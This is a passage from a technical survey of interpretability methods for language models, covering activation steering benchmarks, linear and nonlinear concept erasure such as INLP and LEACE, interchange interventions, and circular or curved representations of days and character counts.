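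They tried this on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, using 210 open-ended prompts such as "Check out this haiku I wrote:", which leave room for almost any topic. They measured how often the intended concept appeared and how coherent the text remained, and compared methods using changes to h of equal size. The lenses beat SAEs and probes on simple, concrete concepts. This is not very surprising, because a lens direction is tied to an output word and the test measured whether the topic appeared in the output. Results varied between concepts and models, and the interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting.

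AxBench tested this at a larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers each in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, Wu and colleagues built 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. They then steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions, trying 14 strengths per concept. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A judging model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

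score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The comparison included several kinds of fine-tuning and a prompt that asked for the concept. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit of the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more probable.

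| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
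| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Even at the best strength, at least 83% of the responses steered with SAE latents failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, as did at least 76% of those steered with difference of means. These percentages follow from the average scores. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for a response rated 1 on everything, so the average of 0.165 for SAE latents means that at most about 17% of the responses scored above zero.

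Raising the strength lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score kept rising with strength at the later layers but rose and then fell at the earlier ones. ReFT-r1 gave the best concept score for any given level of instruction-following, so the direction matters as well as the strength. Training for the output isn't enough by itself, since another method that learned a vector purely by making the example responses more probable scored only 0.026.

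Difference of means may have performed worse because of its training data. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses with the concept, and the model being steered wrote those without it. The two sets also had different mixes of text, code and mathematics. The difference between their average activations should therefore include directions for writing style and subject matter as well as the concept. Wu and colleagues did not test how much this affected the result.

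AxBench covers two of the four criteria fairly well, since it varies the strength of the added direction and scores responses to new instructions. It measures side effects only through fluency and instruction-following, so it would not detect that adding a "cat" direction also made every answer happier. Its main results also don't include a random direction of equal size for comparison.

### Choosing better latents

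The SAE scores in AxBench depend on the latents' labels as much as on the latents, because the concepts came from automatic descriptions of those latents. If a description was wrong, the latent was used to steer towards a concept it didn't represent, whereas the other methods learned that concept from new examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are biased towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they reselected latents by how well each detected the concept in the training data, the average score stayed about the same, at 0.157.

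A latent can detect a concept well and still have little useful effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that responds to the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". They propose scoring each latent separately on the text that activates it and on its effect on the output. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents with high output scores steered better and kept the text more coherent.

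In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best pairs, and clamped those latents in Gemma 2 9B, choosing a strength for each. The resulting scores stayed below prompting, but on several forums they were about level with AxBench's figure for LoRA.

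Part of the improvement came from easier labels, since prompting scored higher on them too. But on the concept score, the only one that depends on the label, latents now scored nearly as high as prompts. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that a good match between label and activation alone accounts for much of the improvement.

That seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents by detection had no effect. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concepts in advance and needed a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. Their result is the better guide to whether a well-labelled latent has the effect its label describes. AxBench is closer to the situation of someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept and has to use whatever latent is available. Jørgensen and Hansen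 call steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Variation between inputs and concepts

The effect of adding a concept direction can also vary between inputs in ways that an average doesn't show. If it raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%, the average effect is an increase of 0.15.

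Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that how well steering worked varied widely from input to input. For some concepts, spurious biases explained much of this variation. Directions often carried over to new settings, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change to the prompt. How well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

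In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours can be steered. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, he took the difference between the activations for the answer that matches the behaviour and those for the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

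The first predictor is how well the individual differences agree with their average. If two questions give differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. If they give (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0), and the cosines are only 0.2, so the average describes neither question well. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction. Both measures take little compute and can be calculated before steering the model, so they are useful for identifying behaviours that may be hard to steer reliably.

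Braun also built vectors from seven different styles of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. They may share a useful component and differ in their other components. If so, equally effective vectors could have quite different side effects. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. A later section covers such concepts.

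### Several directions at once

Adding several directions adds their effects on each linear reading:

⟨b_j, h + Σ s_i a_i⟩ = ⟨b_j, h⟩ + Σ s_i ⟨b_j, a_i⟩.

When several unrelated concept directions are added at once, the shifts they cause in another concept's reading partly cancel, so the typical side effect grows with the square root of the number of directions. In 4,096 dimensions, adding four directions at strength 20 each typically shifts an unrelated concept's reading by about 0.6, compared with 0.3 for one. If a concept counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, the share of absent concepts wrongly read as present rises from about 5% with one added direction to 21% with four. If the added concepts are related, their overlaps with another concept may have the same sign, and the side effect can then grow in proportion to the number of directions.

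The pushes also affect each other's targets. Suppose two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.5 and serve as their own readouts. Adding 10 along each raises each reading by 15. To raise both by 10, we have to solve

s_1 + 0.5 s_2 = 10 and 0.5 s_1 + s_2 = 10,

which gives 6.67 for each. The same calculation works for any number of chosen concepts whose readouts we know, as long as the equations are independent. It does nothing for the concepts left out of it, and it describes only the layer where the push happens. Later layers are nonlinear, so two pushes that each work alone can still carry the activation off a plateau together.

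Steering towards a single concept can also involve several latents, because an SAE may split the concept over them. Pushing only the highest-scoring latent would then miss part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the latents with the best statistical scores was not the best choice across several tasks and steering methods. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these split latents to the selection.

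Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues ran the most careful test of side effects from combined edits, using a model of clinical recordings described by Shi and colleagues. They ranked an SAE's latents by how well they aligned with a concept such as "abnormal", then clamped a growing share of them to their average values in normal recordings. At each step, they used fixed probes to measure the target concept and others that should have stayed the same, and subtracted the result expected from clamping random latents. Some concepts changed selectively, but in other cases performance collapsed on everything or two concepts changed together. The model's representations of age and disease were so entangled that the edits couldn't suppress either one alone.

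## Removing and exchanging concepts

Besides adding a concept to an activation, researchers can remove it or exchange its value for the value from another input. Removing a single direction can stop linear classifiers from learning anything about a concept, but nonlinear decoders can often still detect it. A successful exchange is better evidence than removal that a network uses a concept, because the researcher has to predict a particular new output, not just that the output will change. But this evidence is weak if the procedure for choosing what to exchange is too flexible.

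### Projecting out directions

The simplest way to remove a concept is a projection. For a vector b of length 1, replace h with

h′ = h − ⟨b, h⟩ b.

Removing the component along b makes the reading along b zero for every text and leaves everything at right angles to b unchanged. A probe that used only b can then no longer distinguish between texts.

A new probe may still work, because the projection turns the concept direction a_i into a_i − ⟨b, a_i⟩ b, which is zero only if a_i is parallel to b. In the "cat" and "happy" example, the perfect readout for "cat" is (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) at length 1. Projecting it out of a_cat = (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 a_happy. The edit therefore makes every cat text look like a slightly happy one instead of removing "cat" from the activation, and a new probe can pick up the difference.

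Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the direction it uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

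They tested this on the embeddings of words that lean male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at the start and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Projecting out ten learned directions lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, whereas projecting out ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%.

Each round removes a dimension, along with whatever else the network stored there. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds to remove gender from the vectors of BERT, a language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The accuracy of predicting people's professions from their biographies fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

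Most of these rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference of means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect correct answers in five language models. A single projection trained against a classifier lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 in every model, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

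### The smallest edit that defeats linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction can be enough to erase a concept. It proves that no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess if and only if texts with and without the concept have the same average activation.

A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, spreading scores around their average cannot lower the loss. The classifier therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if every activation equalled its group's average. If the two averages are the same, it would then give every activation the same score, so it cannot beat the best constant prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight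 along their difference to the best constant classifier lowers its loss.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest mean squared change to h, among all edits that consist of multiplying h by a matrix and adding a constant. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the difference between the groups there, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

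r(h) = h − ⟨b, h − μ⟩ δ, where b = Σ⁻¹δ / ⟨δ, Σ⁻¹δ⟩.

Here δ is the difference of means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance of the activations. LEACE reads the concept along one vector, b, and subtracts it along another, δ.

Suppose "cat" and "happy" are each present in half of all texts, independently and at strength 1. Then δ is a_cat, and b is the perfect readout (1, −0.75). For a text with both concepts, LEACE changes h from (1.6, 0.8) to (1.1, 0.8), which is 0.5 a_cat + a_happy. This sets "cat" to its average strength of 0.5 and leaves "happy" unchanged. An ordinary projection along a_cat also equalises the averages, but it produces (0, 0.8), which removes part of a_happy as well.

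The result is this clean only because there are two independent concepts in two dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, b includes interference from the other concepts, so the amount LEACE subtracts depends on them too. If most cat texts are happy, the two groups also differ in happiness, which LEACE has to equalise as well.

On BERT, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, using a set of 18 tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags partly predictable.

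Because LEACE changes activations so little, it can be applied at every layer of a model. Belrose and colleagues fitted it at the first layer, ran the next layer on the edited activations, fitted it again there, and so on. They measured how well the edited models predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
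| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE, parts of speech | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL, parts of speech | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

SAL, an earlier method, also equalises the averages but doesn't adjust for correlations between directions. Researchers who used only SAL would have overestimated how much these models rely on parts of speech.

LEACE may lead to an overestimate too. The edited Pythia 6.9B predicts text worse than token frequencies do, which seems too bad to result only from lacking grammatical categories. Some of the damage probably comes from putting the model in a state it never normally enters. Random directions are also a weak comparison, since they disrupt GPT-2 much less than directions that resemble real data. So the experiment supports the claim that language models use linearly readable parts of speech, but the size of the effect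 is uncertain.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is about average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when both groups have the same average reading. Suppose every text without the concept has a reading of 0, while two thirds of the texts with it have a reading of −1 and one third 2. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the readings. But the AUROC is 0.67 if lower readings count as evidence for the concept, and with groups of equal size, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 83% of texts correctly.

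A concept can also be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable in part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a set of biographies from which no linear classifier can recover gender overall, although one trained only on the nurses' biographies can.

Nonlinear decoders can also use the spread and shape of each group. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word embeddings, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A powerful enough decoder should nearly always recover the concept after LEACE too. The edit gives two prompts the same vector only if their activations differ exactly along δ, so nearly every activation will still identify its prompt. A concept can therefore be called removed only with respect to a particular class of decoders.

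Shrinking a concept's component without removing it entirely does not prevent even a linear decoder from reading the concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) notes that a newly fitted readout can compensate with larger weights.

Nonlinear erasers are meant to make the two groups alike in more than their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match as closely as possible. They can run LEACE first, because an approximate match doesn't ensure equal averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, transform the vectors in many small steps, each reducing a measure of nonlinear dependence on the concept. On three datasets, nonlinear classifiers recovered gender or race from the output of the best earlier methods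 with accuracies 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, and from Obliviator's output with accuracies close to chance.

Erasing a concept also removes useful information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared methods on BERT after erasing gender until classifiers could barely predict it. Accuracy at predicting professions was then about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels during erasure, and about 74% with their own method. Their method trains an encoder to produce a vector z that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation h from z and the concept's value. If z is independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, then z contains everything in h except the concept.

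In practice neither condition holds exactly. The theory also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for gender and profession. When two properties are correlated, no method can erase all of one and keep all of the other, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives bounds on how much a method can keep. Part of the loss depends on the model. With vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available, Obliviator erased gender almost completely with little loss of accuracy on professions.

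Most of these tests use one fixed vector per text and train a new classifier on it. Inside a running network, later layers can undo the edit. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to remove a quantity related to spatial extent from the average activation, but within one attention layer the quantity was nearly as linearly readable as before. LEACE's guarantee covered only the average, and the individual positions presumably still held enough information for the network to rebuild the quantity.

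### Carrying a country from one prompt to another

A model may do worse after a removal because it lacks the concept or because the removal did general damage. Exchanging one concept for another distinguishes these causes better, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer. The basic procedure is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

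Suppose we think a model looks up a city's country and stores it in the activation at the city's name. We can test this as follows.

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", which it should complete with "France". Save the activation h at "Paris" in some middle layer.
2. Run it on "Tokyo is in the country of" and save the activation h_s at "Tokyo" in the same layer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace h with h′ = h + BBᵀ(h_s − h).
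4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and check whether the answer is now "Japan".

The r columns of B are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace we exchange. h′ takes its values within this subspace from the Tokyo prompt and the rest from the Paris prompt. If r equals the width d, we exchange the whole vector. The model should then output "Japan", and presumably also "Japanese" when asked what people in Paris speak, but this shows only that the position carries information about the city.

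To show that the country has its own subspace, we need to find a smaller subspace whose exchange changes the country but not the language. An exchange needs no strength setting, unlike steering, because it takes the value from a second run of the model, on the Tokyo prompt. Swaps in Jacobian-lens coordinates don't take their values from a second run.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns B from examples. The researcher first writes a small algorithm, such as "look up the city's country, then name it", and uses it to work out the right answer after each exchange. If Paris is given Tokyo's country, for example, the right answer is "Japan". The method then performs many exchanges and adjusts B by gradient descent to make the right answers more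 probable, while keeping the network's weights frozen. The final score is the share of exchanges, ideally on new pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Distributed alignment search learns directions whose exchange changes the answer, unlike a probe, which learns directions that predict the country. The search can find a concept spread over thousands of entries of h, which exchanging entries one at a time would miss.

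### Checking that everything else stayed the same

The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers five kinds of entity, including cities, people and verbs, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language. One score measures how often an exchange changes the intended attribute to the source's value, and another measures how often the other attributes keep their original values. The overall score is the average of the two. Copying the entire activation scores close to 100% on the first and close to 0% on the second, while doing nothing gives the reverse, so both have an overall score near 50%.

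On Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained on both goals together. That model is fairly old, but researchers still use the two-part score, for instance in the editing test on which SAEs with nearly random directions did so well.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods more broadly in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks measures how well a method can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm inside an activation. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE latents did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains directly on the outcomes of exchanges, while SAEs train only to reconstruct activations. The comparison with individual entries is stronger evidence against SAEs, because those entries involve no training.

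Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, gave SAEs a better chance by asking how close they come to a dictionary built with full knowledge of the task. They used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier work had traced the attention heads involved. Three facts describe each prompt: who receives the object, who gives it, and which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues approximated the output of these heads as

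h ≈ μ + u_receiver + u_giver + u_order.

The vector for "the receiver is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where Mary receives the object, minus the average activation over all prompts. To change the receiver from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's.

They compared each edited activation with the activation from a real prompt that differs only in the receiver. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation. They also trained linear probes to check that the edit hadn't changed the giver or the order of names.

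An SAE has no latent labelled "the receiver is Mary", so Makelov and colleagues looked for one latent to remove and one to add that would bring the activation closest to the real one. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the three facts (about 100,000 combinations) could make any edit accurately by swapping one latent, but each swap would overwrite the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction came from the removed latent. A good edit is accurate and removes little of the reconstruction.

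Ordinary ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the search could use any active latent instead of only those whose label fitted the edit. However, they had the advantage of being trained on prompts from this task, with exactly three latents active at a time, which matches the three facts. As a control, Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's directions at their random starting values, and its edits were significantly less accurate, as in the similar test by Korznikov and colleagues.

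### Dormant pathways

An exchange can produce the right answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. The same three researchers raised this objection in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They give the example of a network with one input, x, and three hidden entries, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2h_2 + h_3, which equals x. The first entry has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

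If the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 3, then h = (1, 0, 1) and h_s = (3, 0, 3). Suppose we exchange along the direction b = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference h_s − h is (2, 0, 2), and its part along b is (1, 1, 0), so h′ = (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 + 1 = 3, as it should be after a successful exchange, but the third entry, which normally carries x, hasn't changed. Instead, the exchange along b used the information about x in the first entry to change the second entry, which is normally 0.

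Makelov, Lange and Nanda also found such cases in real models, in the task with two names and in factual recall. Distributed alignment search is vulnerable to this problem because it favors any direction that gives the right output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, since it also classes some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Makelov and colleagues had themselves accepted one subspace exchange as genuine, in a place where earlier work had already located the information.

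Even if the reply is right about the definition, the three-entry network shows that a correct output doesn't establish the route. A simple check is to remove from b any part that the next layer ignores and repeat the exchange. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0). The base and the source are both zero along that direction, so the output stays at 1. An exchange along (0, 0, 1) passes the check and gives 3.

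### Maps that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search exchanges values in a linear subspace, but matching a network to an algorithm doesn't require linearity. We could pass h through any invertible function, exchange some of the resulting numbers, and apply the inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on this function.

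Roughly, this is possible because different inputs have different activations. A flexible enough function can identify the input from h, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and make each exchange produce an activation from which the network gives the required answer. The network only needs to be able to give that answer from some activation. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models with random weights. Their maps achieved 100% accuracy on the task with two names, even though these models cannot do the task.

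The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. But that assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and an exchange along straight directions may miss a concept stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. It is much the same problem as with powerful probes, and comparisons can help here as well, even without a perfect rule. Several restrictions make a successful exchange more informative:

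- **A small subspace and a simple map.** With a few fixed directions in a space of thousands, there is little room for the map to compute the answer itself.
- **New entities as well as new prompts.** If the map has seen only some cities during fitting, success on the others can't come from memorising which activation belongs to which country.
- **A randomised network and a wrong algorithm.** If the same procedure succeeds on either of these, its success on the trained network says little. The difference between the scores is what counts.
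- **Unchanged attributes.** The language should survive a change of country, and the edit should replace only a small part of the activation.
- **The expected route.** Later components should respond as they do on a real prompt with the new value, and the effect should survive the check for ignored directions.

The decoder that Simai and colleagues train to erase a concept can also exchange it, by rebuilding an activation with a different value of the concept. They used it to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic by adding the difference between the "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions to the activation h. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, about the same as from adding a fixed direction (0.076), with slightly more fluent text that stayed closer to the prompt. Because the decoder is a flexible nonlinear map, this result is poor evidence about how the model represents toxicity, but that doesn't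 matter if the goal is only to produce less toxic text.

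## Concepts that occupy more than one direction

A single direction with a strength suits a property such as "is in French", which a text has to some degree or not at all. The day of the week, however, has seven values in a cycle, and language models arrange them in a circle. They represent character counts and ages along curves. An activation can still be described as a sum that includes these concepts if some terms can span several dimensions, but adding a fixed vector is often a poor way to change them.

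### Days and months on circles

Some concepts that seem to need several dimensions can be split into simpler ones. The latitude and longitude of a place vary more or less independently, so they are better described as two concepts. Breeds of dog exclude one another, so each can have its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a multi-dimensional concept irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are independent or parts that never occur together. A circle of radius 1 is irreducible. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent, and both are nonzero at most points.

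An SAE has to cover a circle with several latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE latents by the cosines between their directions and scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they were. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle with its items in the right order, and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively.

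To test whether models use the circles that days and months form in their activations, researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, although the days also form a circle in its activations.

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, researchers took the activation at the day's token and fitted a linear map from it to the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's angle on a circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The result is good evidence that the models use the circle, because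 the new point came from a formula and the rest of the activation no longer carried any information about the day. The effect was clearest for days.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answers suggested that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. Positions between the days also have meaning, since the activation for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday and the one for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday.

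The circle is compatible with much of the linear representation hypothesis. A day contributes a weighted sum of two fixed directions, cos θ a_1 + sin θ a_2, to h, though neither direction represents a day by itself. Engels and colleagues suggest replacing each term z_i a_i with V_i f_i, where f_i is a short list of numbers and the columns of V_i are the directions those numbers multiply. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional concepts, and couldn't tell whether such concepts are rare or their method missed them.

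### Counting characters along a curve

If a network stores counts from 1 to 150 along one direction, a linear readout with a threshold can detect counts above 100 or below 50, but it cannot single out counts near 75, because the readout only rises or only falls along the line. If the counts lie on a unit circle instead, a readout pointing toward angle θ_0 gives cos(θ − θ_0) for a count at angle θ. This value peaks at θ_0, so a threshold can pick out any arc of counts.

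In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue a text whose lines have a fixed width, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

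A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This is possible because a curve can rise steadily along one direction while winding through others, like a spiral staircase. The high score therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

The curve has to keep different counts apart without using too many dimensions. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would take 150 dimensions. A plain circle takes only two, but neighbouring counts would be just 2.4 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.999. A curve that ripples through six dimensions is a compromise, but it causes some interference because the cosine between two counts falls below zero and then rises again as the difference between them grows.

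Ten latents cover the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for counts of about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active at once. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also reports latents whose activity rises and then falls with position. It finds that automatic labels often miss these latents' role in counting.

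Two interventions support the claim that the model uses the curve. Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it, which had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a text where the count was 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Making this substitution within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

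Curves also help the model estimate how much space is left on the line. An attention head compares vectors at different positions by multiplying by a learned matrix and then taking an inner product. The result determines where the head takes information from. Suppose the current count is at angle θ_c and the line width at θ_w. If the matrix rotates the count by φ, the inner product is cos(θ_w − θ_c − φ), which is largest when a particular number of characters remains. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do something similar with different offsets. Together, these heads give a more precise estimate. The use of curves may also help explain why the Jacobian lens showed no numbers while a later Claude model was tracking line length.

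### When overlap between related concepts helps

Concepts that each have a single direction can also form a circle, if their directions overlap according to how often the concepts occur together. Prieto and colleagues showed this with a toy network with clipping, which they trained on word lists from Wikipedia. Each of the 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive stretches of text.

Two words that always appear together (z_1 = z_2) can both be stored in one dimension with a_1 = a_2 = 0.71. When both are present, h is 1.41 and the reading for each word is 1. Half of this reading is the word's own signal and half is interference from the other word, so the overlap makes the estimate correct. If only one word appeared, both readings would be 0.5, and no decoder could identify the word from h.

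More generally, suppose the strengths, measured from their averages, vary in no more than d dimensions. The best linear network then recovers them exactly, and the interference in the reading for concept i is

(1 − |a_i|²) z_i,

which is proportional to the signal itself. This arrangement also allows shorter vectors. Without helpful interference, each |a_i|² has to be about 1, for a total of N, whereas here the total is only d. Narrow networks therefore favour it, as does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

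In the Wikipedia data, January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the learned directions for the months form a circle. No two of these directions are orthogonal, but a decoder without clipping still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The limit of d/N that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts doesn't apply here, because it assumes uncorrelated concepts. They also define a measure of whether overlap helps, which compares the reconstruction with the best one possible with orthogonal directions at the same width.

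Clipping still matters because real correlations are never perfect. The network could barely detect "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but related words improved the estimate in 81% of the test examples that contained "Beatles". When those related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and clipping suppressed the false reading. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words at an R² of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

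Prieto and colleagues distinguish these shapes from ones that arise because a network needs to compute with a quantity. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, on data in which no pair of cities appeared more than once. Its city vectors nevertheless formed a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only these coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

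Either explanation could account for the circle of days in a language model. The intervention by Engels and colleagues fits the second, since it showed that the models computed with the angle. But correlations in text could have produced the circle before the models started computing with it.

### From Monday to Thursday

If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced around the circle at intervals of 51.4 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday adds a multiple of the difference between them, (−1.90, 0.43), which moves the activation along the straight line joining the two days.

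Halfway along, the point is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. Its inner products with the seven days' points all lie between −0.22 and 0.20, whereas each day's point has an inner product of 1 with itself. Tuesday and Wednesday still have the highest readings, but at 0.20 they are barely above the typical interference of 0.16 from 100 other active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. With a threshold of 0.5, no day would count as present.

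A rotation avoids this problem. Rotating Monday halfway to Thursday gives (0.22, 0.97), which is still at distance 1 from the centre and has readings of 0.90 for both Tuesday and Wednesday. To rotate a full activation, we replace its two coordinates in the plane of the circle and leave the component perpendicular to that plane unchanged.

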